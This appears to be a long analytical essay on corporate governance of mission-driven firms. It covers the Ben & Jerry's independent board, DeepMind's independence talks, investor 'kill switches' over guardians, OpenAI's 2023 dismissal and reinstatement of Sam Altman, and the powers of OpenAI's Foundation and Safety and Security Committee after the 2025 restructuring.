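The directors had set out to end Zinger's licence, which then had eighteen months left to run. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent ownership of the business, with the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued a few days later, after the deal had closed.

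Ben & Jerry's independent board won some concessions when it settled with Unilever in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights organisations, to be chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on them for at least ten years. But Unilever rejected the first organisations Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements and had not kept its promise about the almonds. Unilever denied the claims.

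Unilever also had power over Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after a dispute over an audit, and by the end of the year it had moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum.

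Magnum amended the bylaws to bar independent directors from serving more than nine years, counting the years they had already served. This removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes. The case was still open in May 2026, and Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose other independent directors.

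### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

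Timing probably explains much of the difference from Ben & Jerry's, whose directors got their rights as a condition of the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. DeepMind was asking for independence from a company that already owned and funded it. Its researchers could threaten to leave, but they would have had to leave DeepMind's work and computers behind. An AI developer that wants outside directors to have lasting rights would do well to grant them before it needs a very large investment, because new investors can make their money conditional on weaker rights.

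### Should investors be able to remove a mission's guardians?

Fried and Reiter call people with this power to override investors "guardians" and argue that they are dangerous if investors cannot remove them. A company can reward its managers for higher profits, but it has no comparable way to reward anyone for benefiting humanity. Guardians whom investors cannot remove answer to nobody and gain nothing from succeeding. They may cost investors a great deal of money and also set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it happened at Ben & Jerry's and again at OpenAI in 2023.

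Their remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors end the guardians' powers, as Anthropic's shareholders can do with the Trust. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that guardians who could lose their positions would still push the company in their direction, but would back off if investors strongly objected. He acknowledged that nobody has tested Anthropic's version.

The Ben & Jerry's case supports only part of this. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month, and rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed takeover attempt as well as the ice cream dispute. The most clearly related losses were smaller. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities; New York's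 fund held $111 million of its shares, and Unilever was worth about $150 billion. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

The directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever transferred the Israeli business over their objections. If they had controlled the trademark completely, they could have let the licence expire. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)* draws nearly the reverse lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that a subsidiary with a social purpose is fatally exposed to a parent company nobody can restrain. The two readings are compatible. Because nobody could dismiss the directors, they could start a fight Unilever did not want and keep it going for years. They lost because Unilever controlled the staff, the money and enough of the brand to act without their consent.

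The usual objection to guardians is that they give way too easily to investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes this more likely. Suppose that using it to remove the guardians would cost investors $5 billion in bad publicity and lost staff. Investors would let the guardians block a model's release if that cost them $1 billion, but not if it cost them $50 billion. Guardians who understood this would approve the $50 billion release without waiting for a vote. They would therefore be powerless over the releases that most need an independent check, since a model worth that much is likely to be among the most capable in the world.

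The limit would be less sharp in practice. A large majority is hard to assemble, some investors may share the guardians' fears, and a public resignation could make the other guardians harder to remove. Still, I expect a kill switch to weaken guardians most where investors have the most money at stake.

Protecting guardians from dismissal is not enough either. The Ben & Jerry's directors had that protection for more than twenty years, and Unilever still reversed their decision within a year. To stop a very profitable release, guardians also need staff who will carry out the refusal and enough money to survive it.

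A court or a public official, rather than investors, could hold the power to remove guardians, and use it only if the guardians neglected or abused their mission. Guardians would then be accountable to someone, but investors, who have the most to gain from a release, could not dismiss them for refusing it. Removal would probably be slower than by a shareholder vote, and a public official might have political reasons to interfere.

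Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. They add that if only one or two AI developers have guardians, competitors will take up the profitable projects those developers turn down, whether or not investors can remove the guardians.

### A minority seat as a guarantee

An AI developer might offer a board seat to a government, a rival or a public body as a guarantee that the recipient will share in the benefits of AI. The German evidence on wages is discouraging, because a government with one seat out of nine would have fewer votes than the worker directors did. The government might get more out of the company by taxing it, regulating it or buying its products, none of which requires a seat.

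Legal duties are another obstacle. A Delaware director's duty of loyalty binds her even if a government nominated her. She can argue that sharing the benefits widely would be good for the company, or that it serves the public purpose of a public benefit corporation, but she cannot put her government's interests first. A rival's nominee would have an even harder time, because the other directors would have good reason to exclude him from discussions of unreleased models, and American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two large competitors.

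An outsider's seat also gives a vote on only one company's board, and the owners can move the business to another company. Ben & Jerry's directors came under a new parent company, and new bylaws ended several of their terms. A developer could similarly move its most valuable model into a new subsidiary, leaving the outsider with a vote in a company that no longer decided much. The seat would be worth having as a guarantee only if it came with a right to veto such transfers and any change to the rules on directors' terms.

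The holder would also need warning before the company acted. The agreement for the sale of Ben & Jerry's provided for court orders to prevent breaches, but the directors sued only after Unilever had completed the transfer to Zinger. Requiring, say, sixty days' notice would let the holder go to court while a judge could still stop the transaction.

An outsider whose main concern is a share of the benefits would usually do better with a contract or shares. If a developer had annual revenue of $50 billion, a right to 2% of it would bring in $1 billion a year, and an auditor could check the payment. A public health service might prefer a fixed amount of access to the company's best models. Companies and their partners can fight over specific promises too, as in the dispute over the almonds, but a court can more easily decide whether a company has paid an agreed sum than whether its board has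 given enough weight to an outsider's interests.

The seat would still be a useful source of information. A director may learn of a planned release or a change of ownership months before the public does, and can object before managers have decided. Confidentiality would limit what she could tell a government or public body, so the terms of the appointment should state what she may report and to whom.

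The German data also offer weak evidence that board seats work better for people who have power elsewhere. Many German workplaces have works councils, elected bodies with their own legal rights over matters such as working hours. Jäger and colleagues estimated that in industries where these councils were common, companies with worker seats paid about 10% to 12% more. Most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for which workers the companies employed, and the remaining 3% to 4% could be chance.

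## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to reinstate him. No court or shareholder overruled the directors, and lawyers who later reviewed the dismissal concluded that the board had been entitled to make it. The actions of the company's staff, executives and largest investor over those five days explain the reversal.

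### A board of six

At the time, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the whole group, including a for-profit business created in a 2019 restructuring to raise capital. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all OpenAI activities. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to PYMNTS, but investors did not elect the nonprofit's directors.

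Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University centre that researches security and technology. If all six voted, the outsiders could not remove Altman without the support of someone who worked for him.

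Sutskever gave them that support. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The nonprofit had the same legal power over its chief executive throughout that year, but nobody could use it until those directors had left.

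### What the outside directors did not know

The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner gave the best-known example in a 2024 podcast interview, saying the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 (Fortune, 2024). She also accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright.

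Toner repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath in May 2026 as a witness in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that the news of the launch had not surprised Toner because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

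McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that a third former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence would count for less on its own.

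The testimony is good evidence that outside directors did not know about the launch beforehand, but it doesn't show why. Few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and managers may not have thought the launch important enough to bring to the board. Even if so, managers were deciding which releases to tell the directors about, and directors who learn of a release from social media have no chance to question it beforehand.

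Another complaint concerned an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. She said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever had described what appears to be the same episode to the outside directors in 2023, in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. But he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Their evidence supports an accusation that Altman misled a senior executive about a safety check, but does not establish that the model skipped the review.

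Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. He took no position on whether the lawyer's facts were true.

The directors had other grievances, including Altman's failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest and his conduct over Toner's board seat. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper and supported Toner's removal for a time, but a few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

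McCauley said the directors had little confidence that they were well enough informed to make decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a board in that position approves most of what managers propose, whatever its legal powers. Better briefings might not have solved the problem entirely. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test their safety, so the directors would have had trouble checking reassuring safety reports even if Altman had sent them all of the reports.

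### The evidence for the dismissal

The outside directors got much of their evidence from two executives. After they discussed Altman with Sutskever, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent all three directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear".

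Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and he did not know of any other director who had. When asked why he hadn't, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In 2025 he still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but as a reason to investigate further.

Secrecy therefore limited what the directors could learn. If they had questioned a dozen employees, they would have learned more about Altman and perhaps about how the staff would react to his dismissal. But Altman would probably have found out, and he might have persuaded a director to change sides, which would have blocked the dismissal because the board needed all four votes.

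### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They named Murati interim chief executive.

OpenAI announced the decision on Friday. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to Murati. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

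On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He did not know which company had approached the other. He testified that the talks were extremely brief and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives also warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition and recalled that she had put it even more bluntly. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human ability in any subject, benefits all of humanity. Directors with that purpose could in principle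 prefer losing the company to keeping it under a leader they could not oversee. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough.

Altman negotiated over the weekend to return, but the talks failed. On Sunday 19 November the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft agreed to hire Altman and Brockman the same night, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*.

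Murati was by then working against the board that had appointed her. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, in which she told him what the directors were saying and whom they planned to replace her with. The messages also suggest that she had already tried to rehire him. She told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the board's choice of Shear.

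On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter demanding that it reinstate Altman and Brockman and that every director resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at a new Microsoft subsidiary, and that they would do so "imminently" if the board refused, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

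The count of signatures rose during the day. Tech Monitor reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the count at 738 of about 770 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the most precise figure for the end of the day, 747 of 770, or 97%, and attributed it to people with direct knowledge. Murati signed first. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever also signed, four days after voting to dismiss Altman.

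The other three directors held out on Monday, while venture capital investors supported the staff's demands. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November, California time, to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, one of the two people the employees had suggested, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board.

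### The WilmerHale review and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers and business partners. The firm also found that the board acted quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion,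 but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Some accounts, including Gioino's, nevertheless attribute the dismissal partly to fears about safety. Toner's testimony helps reconcile this with the review. Fortune (2026) reported that she cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight and said there was no single cause. Directors can lose confidence in their ability to oversee safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale's list of rejected motives also omits Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of Toner's complaint.

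The committee that commissioned the review had an interest in its result, since Altman was already back and the company needed stability. Several findings still favoured the old directors. The lawyers judged that their public statement had accurately described their reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the findings undermine the old board's claim to have followed a "deliberative review process". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

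Musk's lawsuit produced a good deal of sworn evidence but no ruling on Altman's honesty. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours, that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jury did not decide whether his complaint had merit.

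In court, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and cited the former directors' criticisms. Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

The other main witnesses had interests of their own. Toner was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the old board might therefore deserve some suspicion, but he gained nothing by admitting that he had failed to check his own evidence. Murati's criticism of Altman is believable for a similar reason, since she also said she had wanted him to stay. She had complained about his management in a document dated September 2022, and she stood by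 those complaints at the trial.

### Why the board gave way

Loyalty to Altman is the most obvious reason employees signed the letter. Brockman and the three others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign supporting him. But two of the letter's most important signatories had serious doubts about Altman. Murati testified that he had sometimes deceived her, and Sutskever had called him a liar in writing. Murati said she was afraid of the company "completely blowing up". An employee who disliked Altman could have signed for the same reason, especially once most colleagues had signed.

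Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If he had been right, the board could probably have kept Murati in charge while it searched for a permanent chief executive. The outside directors were poorly placed to correct him. He had rarely spoken with Toner or McCauley during 2023, and remembered seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

Employees also had money at stake. Press reports that autumn described a planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees with valuable shares had a strong reason to want the sale to go ahead. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity, but he was not a typical employee, and the list of signatories does not show why people signed. It would help to know whether employees with valuable shares signed more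 often than recent hires with few, but only 23 people did not sign, which is too few for a useful comparison. Without the sale, some employees might have been slower to sign, but Friday's resignations suggest that there would still have been a revolt.

Employees who carried out the threat to leave for Microsoft might have lost the chance to sell their shares in the planned transaction, unless Microsoft compensated them. The prospect of a sale therefore better explains why employees wanted Altman reinstated than why they were willing to leave.

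Microsoft's job offer made leaving much easier. Without it, employees would have had to find jobs separately, and the team would probably have scattered. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them. Murati was worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and to Musk. But only Microsoft was known to have promised a place for everyone, under the leader they wanted. The offer therefore threatened the advantage that Hart and Moore see in being an employer, since the board could no longer count on keeping everyone else after dismissing the chief executive.

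The offer also weakened the argument that the board could let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission. Work on advanced AI might have slowed if the staff had dispersed, but if they had all moved to Microsoft, much of it would have continued in a company where the nonprofit appointed nobody. Even directors who did not care about OpenAI's value had a good reason to avoid that outcome. No director is on record giving this as the reason for settling, so it remains an inference.

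The board lost potential allies by not disclosing its evidence. The letter's signatories complained that the directors had never supplied evidence for their allegations. Although Murati had given the board much of its material, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and neither she nor Shear could get one. On Sunday the board said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it still gave employees no examples.

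A fuller explanation might have won over some staff. The story about ChatGPT was easy to understand, and the one about the safety review would have worried many researchers. But the directors may have hesitated to expose Murati as a source or to publish accusations they had not checked. Altman could also have answered the accusations, and employees who heard both sides might have decided, much as WilmerHale did later, that his conduct was bad but not bad enough to risk the company.

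The directors also had no successor who would defend their decision. On Friday they had expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati and predicted a smooth transition. She was in principle a good choice, because she already led research, product and safety, and employees knew her. But Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and did not tell her team that her conversations with the board had helped cause it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

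That puts a lot of blame on Murati for a problem the board could have anticipated. She had complained about Altman's management, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain. Before they signed anything, the directors needed to know whether she would publicly support the dismissal. If she had refused, they could have looked for someone else or waited. If she had agreed and explained her reasons to the staff, far fewer people would probably have signed the letter. Shear was a much weaker substitute because he came from outside and had no time to earn anyone's trust.

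The order of events helps to separate these explanations. By Friday night, employees were already loyal to Altman, their share sale was at risk, and the board had failed to explain itself, yet the directors held out all weekend. By Monday night, they had also lost the interim chief executive whom the staff knew, Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and 747 people had threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer and the failed succession therefore probably did the most to turn an angry workforce into one the board could not outlast. The board's silence probably contributed to the failed succession, since Murati, the interim chief executive, had asked for a justification she could give to others.

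Legal pressure may also have played a part. Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman (Fortune, 2023). She did not give in at once, but directors who own no shares have little to gain from a long court fight.

### Did the board have real power?

On one reading, the board's power over Altman was only formal. The directors had the legal right and enough votes to remove him, but he returned within a week. Three of the four people who voted against him lost their seats, and he regained his own in March 2024. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the exact opposite of what they saw as their mission. He said Altman was still in charge, while the directors most concerned about safety and leading researchers with similar concerns had left.

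Fried is right about who left, but the dismissal's role in their departures is harder to determine. Sutskever resigned in 2024 and testified that he had a "big new vision" better suited to a new company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of that year after the company disbanded two safety teams. The crisis may have contributed to both decisions, but competition and commercial pressure would have existed anyway.

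The other reading is that the board had considerable power and used it badly. The directors removed Altman and appointed two interim chief executives, the second against the wishes of the company's leadership. They at first refused to reverse their decision when most of the staff demanded it. They also made avoidable mistakes, such as failing to secure Murati's support or to question the witnesses in Sutskever's memo. A more experienced board might have negotiated Altman's departure over several weeks, with a successor ready and Microsoft informed.

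The old board also won concessions in the settlement. The employees had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and only one of the two people they had suggested joined the new board. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and Altman regained his only after an outside investigation. In March 2024 the new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more committees. A company growing as fast as OpenAI might have made some of these changes even without the dismissal.

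The second reading fits more of the evidence. A board with no real power could not have removed the chief executive even briefly, or bargained over who would replace its members. But its power depended on employees and executives accepting its decision, and the directors had done little to find out whether they would. The directors also failed to get what they most wanted, a chief executive they could trust to keep them informed. The changes they did obtain would help later directors oversee Altman only if those directors used them.

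Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied most of the written evidence against Altman, later founded AI companies. According to Gioino, neither gave a separate group of guardians the power to override investors. Their choice is notable because both had seen OpenAI's arrangement from the inside, though it may simply reflect what investors would accept or a founder's wish to stay in control.

### What a single dismissal can show

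One case is not enough to estimate how often a board would lose such a dispute. All the possible causes of the reversal were present at once, so nobody can separate the effect of Microsoft's offer, for example, from the effects of the others. OpenAI was also unusual in that its employees were in great demand, its chief executive was famous, and its largest investor could hire almost the entire company. The case is also well known partly because the board failed so publicly, and a quiet success would have left no staff letter or trial testimony to study.

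The outcome fits the prediction that a dismissal fails when staff can follow the executive to a well-funded employer, but it is a weak test because anyone applying the theory to OpenAI already knows what happened. Cases of other AI developers whose boards dismissed a chief executive would be stronger evidence, especially if some had an agreed successor and others did not.

The crisis tested the board's control over its chief executive, and only indirectly its control over any model. In their public statements that week, the directors did not order anyone to withdraw, restrict or retrain a model. Employees might have reacted very differently if the board had ordered a delay to a single release. They would have had much less to accept, since they could have kept their leader, their jobs and probably their shares, and some might have agreed with the board.

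The crisis could have affected later decisions about models. If chief executives concluded that a dismissal was unlikely to last, the threat of dismissal would be weaker, and a board would find it harder to enforce a refusal to release a model. Directors would also need to know about a release beforehand to block it. At least three former directors testified that the board had not been told in advance about the release of ChatGPT, which came a year before Altman's dismissal.

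## The rights of OpenAI's nonprofit since the crisis

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business it controlled. A public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would have pursued charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected that the nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, which is different from building it, and that giving up control would threaten that purpose. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in May that many legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts". By then, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys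 general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI has published its account of the new structure, and the two attorneys general have published their conditions for not objecting. These documents show who has the authority to make decisions at OpenAI, but not who makes them in practice. Some of the most important details are in a contract and a board resolution that OpenAI has kept private.

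### Who owns the company and who appoints its directors

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, not from the size of its stake. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Microsoft has slightly more stock than the Foundation but appoints no directors.

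Other shareholders have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the company's certificate of incorporation, says that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaigners worry that investors will use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. For now the risk looks small. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of their own shares to succeed. They would need Microsoft's votes, because the remaining shareholders together held only 47% at closing. If they did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

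OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the holder of those shares. It also needs approval to create most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors. Rights like these would have been useful to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's when their new parent company rewrote the bylaws. Moving a valuable model to another company in the same group might not count as a sale, and so might not need the Foundation's approval. But the safety committee would keep its authority over the model, because that authority extends to affiliates that OpenAI controls.

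The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general must get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. The notice gives him time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change himself.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Not For Private Gain objects that the power to appoint and remove directors means little if the people who hold it appoint themselves and are loyal mainly to the company.

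The attorneys general allowed directors to serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but set conditions. Directors who do so must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Within a year, at least two directors had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the second, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. Both may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

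In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its own board and the company's. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are significant OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked for more detail on how it would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

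The restructuring apparently also made the chief executive harder to dismiss. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relies on an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness. OpenAI Group now has eight such directors, so six would have to agree, and Kolter and Christiano would have no vote.

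The Foundation may have a way around this, provided a simple majority of its board can remove company directors. Suppose that Kolter, Christiano and four of the eight outside directors want to remove the chief executive. They have four votes on the company's board and need six. But they have a six-to-five majority on the Foundation's board, so they could remove two opponents from the company's board. They would then have four votes out of six, exactly the two-thirds required. However, two removals would be hard to keep secret, and the chief executive could use the time to rally staff and investors.

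### What directors may consider in safety decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company's charter contains this rule. A director who approved a dangerous release to raise revenue for shareholders would therefore breach a duty, whereas at an ordinary public benefit corporation the same vote could count as a reasonable balance between profit and public benefit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

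The mission is broad enough to support opposite decisions, even among directors who don't consider shareholders' profits. One director might refuse a release because the model is dangerous, while another might approve it because she believes a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

It is also unclear which decisions count as safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. If managers present a decision as purely commercial, the ordinary balancing duty applies. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering, for example, lobbying, where profit and the mission could easily conflict. Before 2025, the mission took priority in every kind of decision. The nonprofit also had a reserved right to govern artificial general intelligence, but it can now do so only through its safety powers and its choice of directors.

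In its charter of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The attorneys general required the company to adopt these principles. But campaigners note that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's legal charter, and argue that it therefore does not legally bind the company.

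The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The warrant probably has little effect on any one release, since a few months' delay should not much affect the share price in 2040, and the Foundation's existing stake matters more. At the closing valuation, a decision that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the Foundation $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity, and its directors might sincerely regard that as a loss to the mission.

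### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, joined later that year and replaced Bret Taylor as chair.

Under the 2025 agreements, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. California's memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. On paper, so managers need the committee's consent, which is a stronger power than the one described in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, where the committee can reverse managers' decisions.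 As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework to mention the approval right.

The agreements are less clear about training and internal use. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development must include training. The approval right has the same scope, which suggests that the committee could refuse consent for a training run. But the only drastic measure the agreements name is halting a release, and the words "up to and including" could mean the committee can do nothing stronger. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. Only the broader reading would help if a model caused harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

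#### Information and staff

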